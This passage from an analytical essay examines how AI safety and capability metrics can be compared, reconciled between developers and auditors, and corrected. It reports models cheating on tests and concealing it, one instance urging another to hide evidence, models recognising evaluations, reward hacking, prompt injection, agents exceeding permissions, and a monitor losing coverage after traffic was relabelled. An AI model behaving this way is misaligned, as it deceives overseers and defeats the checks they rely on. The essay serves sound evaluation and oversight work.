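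More realistic tests should help. UK AISI built a harness that imitates real working conditions, and models couldn't reliably distinguish real tasks run through it from the originals. They could still, to some extent, recognise the scenarios designed to test safety. A sabotage test has to include an opportunity for sabotage, which may look suspicious if it is unusually convenient. A model that recognises a test might also behave worse, if it treats the test as a harmless exercise.

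Anthropic lists as a limitation in its August Risk Report that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe," and it warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. These warnings are welcome, but readers can't use them to adjust the 3.1% figure.

METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol gives another reason why a falling misbehaviour rate is hard to interpret. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly overt ways, and OpenAI noticed and reported it. The reported incidents included a model trying to get another instance to conceal evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught this behaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

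Taken too far, this argument would make high rates reassuring because someone caught the misbehaviour and low rates alarming because nobody did, so a fall could never count as good news. A fall should carry more weight when other evidence agrees with it, such as fewer incidents in closely monitored real use or better results on tests that the developer never used in training. In a post about alignment assessments, an author at Redwood Research was unsure whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year after the post.

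### Training for the test and running out of room

Scores can also improve because the model was trained on the questions. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first wrote that it had trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. It had in fact used a mixture of the public training and test questions. Scores on the public test questions would therefore have been uninformative, but the scores Anthropic reported were still informative because they came from a semi-private set it had not trained on.

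Developers are supposed to train away the behaviour that safety tests measure, such as giving harmful answers about drugs. But this training may teach a model to avoid only the failures that the test can detect. METR praised OpenAI for not training against Sol's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, because doing so could teach the model to hide its intentions. A report should therefore disclose whether the developer trained on the test or close imitations of it, and include results from questions kept out of training.

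Other tests become useless because models get too good at them. CORE-Bench asks an AI system to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) also found that tests meant to stay difficult for years lasted only months.

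Mythos 5.1 scored 98.0% in the Firefox test, so the next model can improve on it by at most two percentage points, however much better it is at hacking. Tests for rare misbehaviour have the same problem near zero. If a developer sees no failures in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the failure rate is roughly 3/n. With 250 trials, that is 1.2%, so two models with true failure rates of 0.1% and 1% could both score zero.

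Developers change their tests over time. Anthropic says the Opus 4.6 system card includes new and harder tests of safeguards. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to Petri, the company's three-month-old open-source tool for automated tests of model behaviour, along with measures to make models less likely to notice a test. Both changes probably improved the tests, but a higher misbehaviour score under version 2.0 could mean a worse model or a more convincing test. Telling these apart requires running the old models through the new version.

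### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Some measurements have no list of questions and answers and depend on judgement from the start. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic plans to publish this and related metrics regularly, so the index is an early test of whether such a series can work.

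The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August.

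*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the most detail on how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and separate Claude models assigned the ratings.

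Claude thus produced both the evidence and the ratings for an index of its own importance. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic also warns in its own guidance that AI graders may favour models from the same developer. Business Standard reports that when Anthropic tested how well a model could judge AI safety research proposals, the model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Rating automation is a different task, so that result is only a reason to check Claude's ratings. Anthropic could have people rate a few hundred of the same tasks and publish how often they agree with Claude.

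The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change because the index counts only tasks that reach AL4. By August, over 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of all tasks up one level, which would raise the average rating by only 0.25 on a scale of five. An accompanying table with the share of tasks at every level would let readers check this.

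The choice of tasks may also affect the comparison. If Anthropic applied its July list to February, it missed any work that staff did in February but had dropped by July. If it keeps the July list for next year, the list will gradually stop resembling the company's work. Price indices have the same problem when people stop buying some of the goods in the basket. Statisticians usually update the basket at set times and, for a while, calculate the index with both the old and new baskets.

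The index also does not measure whether AI progress is speeding up. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, relative to the rate the company has seen and would expect without significant AI contributions. The doubling must plausibly result in large part from automated research, and the trend must seem likely to bring even faster progress if it continues. For example, if computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by about 81, or two normal years of progress in one. The policy explicitly distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity.

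The 26% figure measures the share of work done by AI, while the threshold measures how fast capabilities improve, and no formula converts one into the other. If AI made 26% of a fixed amount of work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The real effect could be greater, because AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, because people have to supervise the AI and experiments still need time and computing power.

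Thezvi reports that METR estimated AI had sped up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3, and argues that Anthropic therefore can't confidently say it is below the threshold. The estimate is for the internal Model 4, not Mythos 5.2. It is close enough to 2 that Anthropic should respond carefully, but it would settle whether Anthropic is below the threshold only if METR's factor means the same thing as the policy's "rate of progress".

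Biological risk assessments raise a similar question about thresholds. Graders estimated that what expert teams produced with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the next danger threshold. Thezvi agreed, but asked how high the figure would have had to be. Unless Anthropic announces that figure in advance, it can keep reporting higher estimates without committing itself to any response.

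### Outside series

An outside organisation can at least give every company's models the same test. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 language models on the same five benchmarks, which covered risks such as violence, fraud and harassment. It cited a finding that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but as of March 2024 evaluations of the leading models had used only 12 of them.

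Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, launched a more current series, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in December 2026. It has 17 measures and focuses on models acting as agents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the measures include reward hacking (using a loophole to score well without doing the task), manipulative design, excessive token use and ideological bias. Another measure covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

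Results vary widely across models and tests, and a single overall safety score would conceal these differences. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra engaged in reward hacking 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the prompt injection test, however, two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, and an Nvidia model did worst, at 94.3%.

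The smaller gaps deserve less attention. The reward hacking test has 25 scenarios, so a model that cheats every time in one and never in the others scores 4%. The difference between Astra and the two Claude models could come from a single scenario. Running the same scenarios more times wouldn't rule this out, but testing a larger variety of scenarios would. The difference between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too large for one scenario to explain.

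Press reports leave unclear what the 2.3% prompt injection rate measures. iAfrica describes it as the rate of compromise "within 15 attacks", which suggests the share of cases in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* refers to the probability of compromise "across 15 different attacks", which could also mean an average per attack. If attempts are independent, an average of 2.3% per attack would give an attacker about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. Readers need to know which definition applies before they can compare the figure with another company's.

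Reports also disagree about how Gray Swan assembled the tracker. The company developed 12 new tests with Nvidia. UA.News treats these tests as separate from the tracker, but Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that they brought the tracker's total to 17. If so, Nvidia helped design most of the tests in a tracker that ranks its own models, although its last place in the prompt injection test hardly suggests favouritism.

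Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the conclusions, but its customers include the kind of company it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private testing for AI developers and a form of safety training for builders of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The tracker's finding that such models are generally more vulnerable helps sell that training. The finding may still be right, and other testers could check it if Gray Swan published enough of its method.

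A second outside series gives very different numbers for what sounds like the same behaviour. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, cheating in 11% of cases, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the next lowest, at 39%. In Gray Swan's test, OpenAI's models had taken the first four places. CheatBench may have used earlier OpenAI models, but the two tests also differ in their tasks and definitions of cheating. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, says instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, so scores can also depend on the prompt.

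Averaging the two measures would be a mistake. Each can still be used to track whether cheating is becoming more or less common, as long as its definition and tasks stay the same. Both put Grok and Gemini models far above Opus 5.5, and their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

### What a comparable metric needs

A metric in a regular report should meet the following specification. The right-hand column applies it to the invented example.

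| Element | What the developer publishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What the metric is meant to measure and what counts as a failure | Answers that give practical help with the requested harm; unnecessary refusals reported separately |
| Frozen core test set | The number of questions in each category, and confirmation that they have not changed | The same 1,000 prompts in March and June |
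| Configuration | Model snapshot, harness, system prompt, reasoning effort and grader, with results for safeguards on and off | The final snapshot in its release configuration, and again without safeguards |
| Sample size and interval | Failures, trials and the statistical method | 12 of 1,000; 95% interval 0.7% to 2.1% by Wilson's method |
| Version number | A new number whenever the definition, questions or scoring rules change | Version 1 |
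| Overlap period | Results from the old and new versions on the same models | Both versions for two consecutive reports |

Behavioural tests should also report how often the model appeared to recognise the test, and whether the developer had trained on similar scenarios.

Reusing a frozen set of questions conflicts with Anthropic's advice to use new and varied data, since old questions leak into training. To address this, a developer can keep the frozen core private and add a batch of fresh questions to each report. If the failure rate falls on the core but not on the fresh questions, the model has probably learned the core questions. Using the same core each time also lets the developer compare answers prompt by prompt, which removes some of the random variation between samples.

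When the core is no longer useful and has to be replaced, the overlap period lets readers compare results across versions. Suppose version 1 gives 1.2% for the old model and 0.8% for the new one, and a harder version 2 gives 6% and 5%. Readers can see that the new model did better on both. Without the overlap, they would see 1.2% followed by 5% and might think that safety had become much worse. The old model's rate rose by a factor of 5 between versions and the new model's by 6.25, so the developer should not convert old results into new ones by multiplying them by a single factor.

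Several kinds of claim could meet this standard now. Claims about rates of harmful answers and unnecessary refusals can meet it most easily, because developers can keep the prompts fixed and run thousands of them cheaply. Developers can also measure the strength of a safeguard if they give every attacker the same number of attempts, but a fixed automated attacker will fall behind real ones, so they will have to update it.

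Companies can also count what happens in their own operations. Mint reports that a monitor checks all agent actions on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before they are executed, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of over a billion decisions in August. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. Comparing these figures between reports requires fixed definitions of a "decision" and of "safety work", but the figures don't depend on whether a model recognises a test. The block rate needs particular care because it could fall if agents behave better or if someone loosens the monitor.

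Capability scores can be compared from one report to the next for a while, provided the harness stays the same and models can still score higher on the test. Developers should expect to replace these tests often, and should plan a period of running the old and new tests together before the old one saturates.

Misbehaviour rates from simulated scenarios are only partly comparable from one report to the next. A developer can keep the scenarios the same and count the failures, but nobody yet has a reliable way to correct for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Readers should treat a large fall in the rate as evidence that the model behaves better in the test, and look elsewhere for confirmation. The R&D Automation Index is also worth continuing, once people have checked the ratings and Anthropic has settled on a fixed list of tasks.

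An overall claim such as "the risk of catastrophic misalignment is low" cannot meet the specification because it has no agreed unit, sample or scoring rule. Cotra's approach of publishing the underlying evidence suits such claims better. If Anthropic changes its rating from "low" to "very low" in the next Risk Report, readers will need to know which evidence changed and whether the company would have reached the new rating under its previous reasoning.

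## What to do when a developer's figure and an auditor's figure differ

Two parties can get different results for the same model even when they test it in the same week. In the invented example, the developer found 12 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts and published a rate of 1.2%. An auditor writes 1,000 new prompts, uses them in longer conversations with the model, and finds 30 harmful answers, or 3.0%. The two tests may have measured different things, so the gap alone doesn't show that the developer hid more than half of the danger, as a newspaper might report.

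### Why two figures differ

The two parties may have tested different versions of the model, or the same version behind different safeguards. For example, on Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on coding and other work done by typing commands, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5, which has the same weights, scored 84.3%, both in Anthropic's harness (R&D World, *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores*, 2026). Fable's stricter filters probably caused the difference.

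The developer and the auditor may also have used different versions of a benchmark, with different questions. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, version 4.0 dropped eight of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 and revised 20 others, so the two versions are noticeably different tests. Sometimes only the grader changes. *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists a version 4.1 with the same 66 tasks but updated verifiers, the programs that check whether the model succeeded.

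Testers also put different amounts of effort into elicitation and report their runs differently. One may report a single run, another the average of three, and a third the best of five.

The developer and the auditor may also divide by different totals. When METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring, it found that part of the system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Charnock and colleagues report that changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic, so the monitor no longer covered it. A developer that counted only traffic labelled as Claude Code could honestly report complete coverage, while an auditor that counted all agent traffic would get a lower figure.

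Finally, some gaps are due to chance.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that created the ARC-AGI-3 test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the nonprofit's standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. In the test, an agent has to work out the rules and goal of each unfamiliar game without instructions, and its score depends on how efficiently it acts compared with people.

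The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model writes its own notes and can carry them forward through the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation that has become too long.

OpenAI had objected to the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about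 a sixth as much output. OpenAI ran that experiment itself and wanted a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the finding.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
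| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores are each the best of six settings, and they used different levels of reasoning effort (maximum for the 62.7%, high for the 99.9%). The 37-point gap between them therefore does not isolate the effect of the harness, which was 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. Small differences within the adapter column may be noise, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

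Both headline figures are accurate. ARC Prize obtained both from the same model on the same restricted set of games and labelled each with the harness used. The standard harness is designed to compare models under equal conditions, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it.

The fair comparison with earlier models therefore uses the standard harness throughout. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on that harness and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol and twice as high as Opus 5, although Opus 5 ran at high effort and the other two at maximum. Constantin found that many reports, including one in her own publication, had instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which makes an eightfold improvement look almost thirteenfold. The closest thing to an adapter score for Sol is OpenAI's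 38.3%, but it comes from a different set of games.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep its harness minimal. It wants to measure the model's intelligence, and people can build much of their own intelligence into a harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. This is a strong argument against harnesses that contain strategies for particular games, but a weaker one against the adapter, which only manages the model's memory.

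Large harness effects may not be limited to OpenAI's models. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Opus 5 reached that score with Strands' own harness. If the claim holds up, Opus 5 and Astra score about the same with a good harness but differ by more than 30 points with the standard one.

### What carries over to safety results

ARC-AGI-3 measures general capability, so OpenAI had an incentive to find the harness that gave the highest score. In a test of dangerous capability, a developer has an incentive to find the one that gives the lowest. If it tested its model's hacking skill with a harness that kept discarding the model's reasoning, it would get a reassuringly low score, even though a competent attacker could easily get better results from the same model.

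For that reason, decisions about dangerous capability should normally rest on the higher of two valid figures. The figures need to be valid because a model can also get a high score by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. The standardised figure is still better for comparing companies.

Tests of misbehaviour and safeguards have no such simple rule. A model that retains its reasoning throughout a long task may have more opportunity to plan misbehaviour, or it may keep better track of what it was told not to do. The more relevant figure comes from the setup closest to how people use the model, but people often use it in several ways. In the invented example, 3.0% may be right for long conversations and 1.2% for single prompts.

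It is hard to find a public case in which an outside evaluator recalculated a developer's published safety percentage and got a different answer. METR's dispute with Anthropic over the February Risk Report was instead about whether the evidence supported the conclusion. One reason for the shortage is probably that developers rarely give outsiders the transcripts they would need to recalculate a percentage.

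To compare its figure with a developer's, an auditor needs to know the test conditions and the number of trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, informed by the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something other than its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra did so in 0% of cases. The passage does not specify whether Astra's safeguards were also off, or how many trials OpenAI ran. If it ran 100 independent trials, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. An auditor's finding of 2% would then be consistent with OpenAI's result, but a finding of 20% would contradict it unless the two had used different safeguards, tasks or definitions of an authorised target.

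### A gap of less than two points

Most gaps will be much smaller than the one on ARC-AGI-3. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, it reported a score of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*. Journal du Net's comparison of the two companies' models, *Code, bureautique, recherche*, gives Artificial Analysis's score for Astra as 59.6%.

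Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks three times, for a total of 198 attempts, and averages the results. It originally published 59.1% for Astra, which is 117 successes. One more success would make it 59.6%, so a single attempt could account for the change. No whole number of successes out of 198 rounds to 57.9%, so whoever produced Anthropic's figure must have used a different number of attempts or averaged them differently.

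The gap of 1.7 points equals about one task in 66, and chance could easily produce it. If the attempts were independent, a score near 59% from 198 attempts would have a standard error of 3.5 points. The harness could also explain the gap. Artificial Analysis (2026) published a second score for Astra, 56%, from tests in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Its two scores therefore differ by more than its main score differs from Anthropic's.

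Anthropic and Artificial Analysis disagreed more about Opus 5.5 than about Astra. Anthropic reported 66.4% for Opus 5.5, its own model, and 57.9% for Astra, a lead of 8.5 points. Artificial Analysis scored both models at 59.6%. Anthropic's figures were therefore 6.8 points higher for its own model and 1.7 points lower for its competitor's.

OpenAI's figures had shown a similar pattern on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In the scores that R&D World collected, OpenAI reported 84.3% for Mythos 5, compared with 88.0% from Anthropic's harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%, which is 4.5 points above the first figure and 0.8 above the second. Such differences can arise without dishonesty, because each company knows best how to get good results from its own model. But if the same thing happened with safety metrics, every company could publish a table in which its own models looked safest.

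### Reconciling 1.2% with 3.0%

A reconciliation is an itemised explanation of why two figures for the same thing differ. The first check is whether chance could explain the whole gap, which is 1.8 percentage points in the invented example. The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂). With rates of 1.2% and 3.0% and 1,000 prompts each, it is about 0.64 points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 0.5 to 3.1 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

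The developer then shares its original transcripts, and both parties grade them again under one written standard. They find eight harmful answers that the developer's grader had passed. The developer's count rises from 12 to 20 and its rate from 1.2% to 2.0%.

| Item | Harmful answers per 1,000 | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's published figure | 12 | 1.2 |
| Harmful answers the grader missed | +8 | +0.8 |
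| Developer's figure after re-grading | 20 | 2.0 |
| Conversation length, different prompts or chance | +10 | +1.0 |
| Auditor's figure | 30 | 3.0 |

The remaining 1.0-point gap could be due to chance. Its standard error is now √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000 + 0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or about 0.70 points, so the 95% interval (1.0 ± 1.96 × 0.70) runs from about −0.4 to +2.4 points and includes zero. But the interval also includes a gap of two points, which would mean that the auditor's method produces twice as many harmful answers as the developer's, so the developer can't claim that the two figures agree.

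The re-grading has to be even-handed. If the graders look only for harmful answers that the developer missed, the developer's count can't go down. They should also re-read the 12 answers already marked harmful and all of the auditor's transcripts, ideally without knowing whose transcripts they are reading. The table assumes that re-grading left the auditor's figure of 30 unchanged.

To explain the remaining difference, the developer and auditor need to separate the effect of conversation length from that of the prompts. They can run the developer's old prompts as longer conversations and the auditor's new prompts as single questions, with the same model, safeguards and grader. If both sets of prompts produce harmful answers more often in longer conversations, length is the cause. If the auditor's prompts produce harmful answers more often in both formats, those prompts are harder. If neither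 pattern appears in a large enough test, the original difference was probably due to chance.

An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 2.0% and 3.0% requires about (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97)/0.01², or roughly 3,800, conversations in each format, so another 1,000 prompts would not be enough. Running the same prompts in both formats usually reduces that number, because the two results for each prompt can be compared directly.

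The developer's release decision can't wait for that test, though. Its own transcripts now show 2.0%, which is above the release limit of 1.5%. (Whether it must also formally restate the 1.2% depends on its rules for corrections.)

### A procedure

Developers and auditors could agree on the following steps before either has a result to defend.

1. **Exchange configurations.** Each party gives the other its full configuration, the test version and the number of runs, including runs it did not publish. ARC Prize publishes its harness code and replays of the games, which makes it much easier for a developer to find out why its model did badly. For dangerous material, the exchange can be confidential.

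2. **Re-grade shared transcripts.** Graders from both sides mark the same answers independently and publish how often they disagreed. This is cheap, and it should come before any new testing.

3. **Rerun the test under each other's conditions.** The parties should change one thing at a time and report every combination they try. The order can affect the explanation, as Astra's scores show. Starting from 62.7% at maximum effort, a change of harness adds 35.9 points and a change to high effort then adds 1.3. In the opposite order, the change of effort subtracts 7.9 points and the change of harness adds 45.1. Both routes end at 99.9%, but they give the harness a different share of the gap.

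4. **Publish an itemised reconciliation.** It should look like the table above, with a line for whatever remains unexplained. The parties should not assign that remainder to a convenient cause.

5. **Print both figures if they still disagree.** The figures should appear side by side with their configurations and intervals. An average would describe neither test. In the invented example, an average of 2.5% would be wrong for single prompts and for long conversations if length turned out to be the cause.

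The procedure needs a deadline, or a developer could keep an unwelcome figure unpublished by requesting more tests. ARC Prize promises to publish within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the evaluation if the model is already public, and sponsors cannot extend this deadline. A safety auditor could adopt the same limit and mark its figure as provisional if the two figures have not been reconciled by then.

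### Who should have the last word

Developers have a reasonable claim to decide how a test should run. They know how their models work and what settings customers use, and outsiders get this wrong. OpenAI, for example, was right that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness held Sol back. A developer also has to answer to customers and courts for what it publishes, so it should not have to endorse a number it believes is false. However, it gains from a favourable result and is likely to investigate an unfavourable figure much harder than a flattering one, so even honest corrections would all be in its favour.

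The case for trusting an auditor's figure is that the auditor is independent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating the ones a company has chosen. If they do, auditors' figures will often differ from developers' figures by design, and a gap won't be a scandal. But auditors also make mistakes, and they don't always follow their own rules. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, while the listed costs of its Astra runs range from $17,332 to $49,791. There may be a good explanation, such as donated computing credits, but the reconciliation should still include an auditor's departures from its stated method.

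A third party could decide when the developer and auditor can't agree. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its testing policy, and its board consults them when deciding which outside claims to verify. They don't review individual results. A similar panel for safety metrics would be most useful for settling definitions before a test, such as what counts as a harmful answer. It would be too slow to rule on every two-point difference, and its members would need access to the same confidential transcripts as the auditor.

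Charnock and colleagues propose a procedure for more serious disagreements. The developer would make a senior employee accountable for responding to the evaluator's findings and publish which recommendations it intends to follow. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As these assessments mature, particularly serious concerns would go to a government body if other mechanisms failed. No developer has adopted all of these proposals.

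Existing rules differ in how far they let auditors disagree publicly with developers. Anthropic's external reviewers may publish their objections to a Risk Report. Transluce may not publish results for OpenAI's internal-only models, so the public would not find out if its figure for one of those models differed from OpenAI's. Neither set of rules appears to include a procedure for reconciling conflicting figures.

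It would probably be best if nobody had final say over the number. The developer and the auditor would each control their own figure, and neither could edit or suppress the other's. Logs and transcripts would settle questions of fact, such as how many answers there were and which model produced them. A panel could rule on definitions.

Release decisions are different because the developer has to act before the dispute is settled. Until the parties reconcile their figures, the developer should use the less favourable one, provided that it comes from a valid test of the risk in question. This lets a careless auditor delay a launch, which is another reason for a short deadline. The rule would make no difference in the invented example, because the developer's own re-graded count of 20 already exceeds the 15 that its limit allows.

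## When an earlier result should be corrected or restated

In the invented example, the developer's re-graded transcripts contain 20 harmful answers, not the 12 it published. The model and its answers have not changed, so the published 1.2% was wrong when it came out. The auditor's 3.0% does not show that figure to be wrong, because it comes from longer conversations that the developer never claimed to have tested. Developers need a rule for telling these two situations apart before they know whether the next correction will make them look better or worse.

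### How accountants decide

Accountants have had rules for decades on when to correct or restate earlier results. US companies follow Topic 250 of the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 250), and companies in many other countries follow International Accounting Standard 8 (IAS 8). Both standards distinguish errors from changes in estimate and changes in method.

An error is a mistake in the original accounts. Under ASC 250, errors include wrong arithmetic, misapplied accounting rules, and overlooking or misusing facts that existed when the company prepared the accounts. Under IAS 8, the test is whether reliable information was available at the time and whether the company could reasonably have been expected to obtain and use it. A company corrects a material error by restating the old figures.

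A change in estimate results from new information. Suppose a company expects a machine to last ten years and learns in year four that it will last only seven. The company spreads the remaining cost over the machine's shorter life and does not restate its earlier accounts, because they were reasonable when it published them.

When a company changes an accounting method, such as how it values its inventory, it normally recomputes earlier years under the new method so that readers can compare the years. "Recasting" is a useful name for this because the old figures were not wrong, and "restatement" implies a mistake.

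In safety metrics, a grader's failure to notice eight harmful answers is an error. Raising a risk rating after a new kind of incident is usually a change in estimate, and testing longer conversations is a change in method.

Companies have to restate their accounts only for material errors, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Many companies used to assume that an error under 5% was immaterial. In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (1999), the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, accepted 5% as a first screen but not as the only test. A smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, raises managers' pay, or makes the company appear to meet a condition of a loan. A release limit for an AI model is much like a loan condition, since a small difference in the figure can determine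 whether the company has kept its promise.

If a US-listed company concludes that investors should no longer rely on accounts it has issued because they contain an error, it must announce this within four business days under Item 4.02 of the SEC's Form 8-K. The company must identify the accounts and describe the error, but it can publish the corrected numbers later. It then reissues the old accounts in what accountants call a "Big R" restatement. In a "little r" restatement, the company instead revises the old figures the next time it presents them for comparison. Companies use this option for errors that were not material to the old accounts but would distort the current year's accounts if corrected all at once.

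Emissions reporting is closer to safety metrics in that companies measure their progress against a base year. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's corporate standard, a company sets its own policy for recalculating the base year and discloses the threshold it uses. It recalculates after a significant merger or sale, a change of method, an improvement in its data, or the discovery of errors, including small errors that add up. It does not recalculate for ordinary business growth. It should apply the policy whether the change raises or lowers the figure, even if its progress then looks worse.

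Brundage and colleagues borrowed from financial auditing in their proposals for AI, but nobody involved in the cases below classified the corrections by accounting rules. The analogy is imperfect because AI developers have few of the detailed shared standards that accountants use to judge errors. A published safety figure can still be judged against the method its developer claimed to use. If the developer said it had counted every answer that gave practical help with the requested harm but missed eight, it made an error by its own definition.

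### A new method and a mistake at METR

METR revised its time horizons (the length of task a model completes half the time) twice in early 2026. On January 29, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the series, which moved the tests to different software and enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. METR also updated 53 tasks.

The new tasks and software were a change in method. But METR had removed or updated tasks mainly because their descriptions were confusing, models could easily cheat on them, or the scoring contained errors. Repairing faulty scoring corrects an error. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes in the new version, and readers can't tell how much of that increase came from repairs and how much from new tasks.

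METR isolated the effect of the software by running the same tasks in the old and new versions. On the new task set, OpenAI's o3 model had a time horizon of 116 minutes in the old software and 119 minutes in the new. Running the original tasks with only the repairs would have isolated the effect of the repairs too.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old series. It left out the rest because some were no longer available, very old ones such as GPT-2 would have needed a different harness, and others had been far behind the best models at release. METR published the old and new estimates side by side, and its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still offers the original series.

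The work was careful, but the trend still changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty and that it was therefore measuring a slightly different quantity, which makes a new version number the right label for the revised estimates.

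On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. It had meant to find the horizon h and slope β that maximised the log-likelihood L of each model's results, but the software maximised 10 × L − β² instead. The β² term penalised steep curves and made every fitted curve slightly too shallow.

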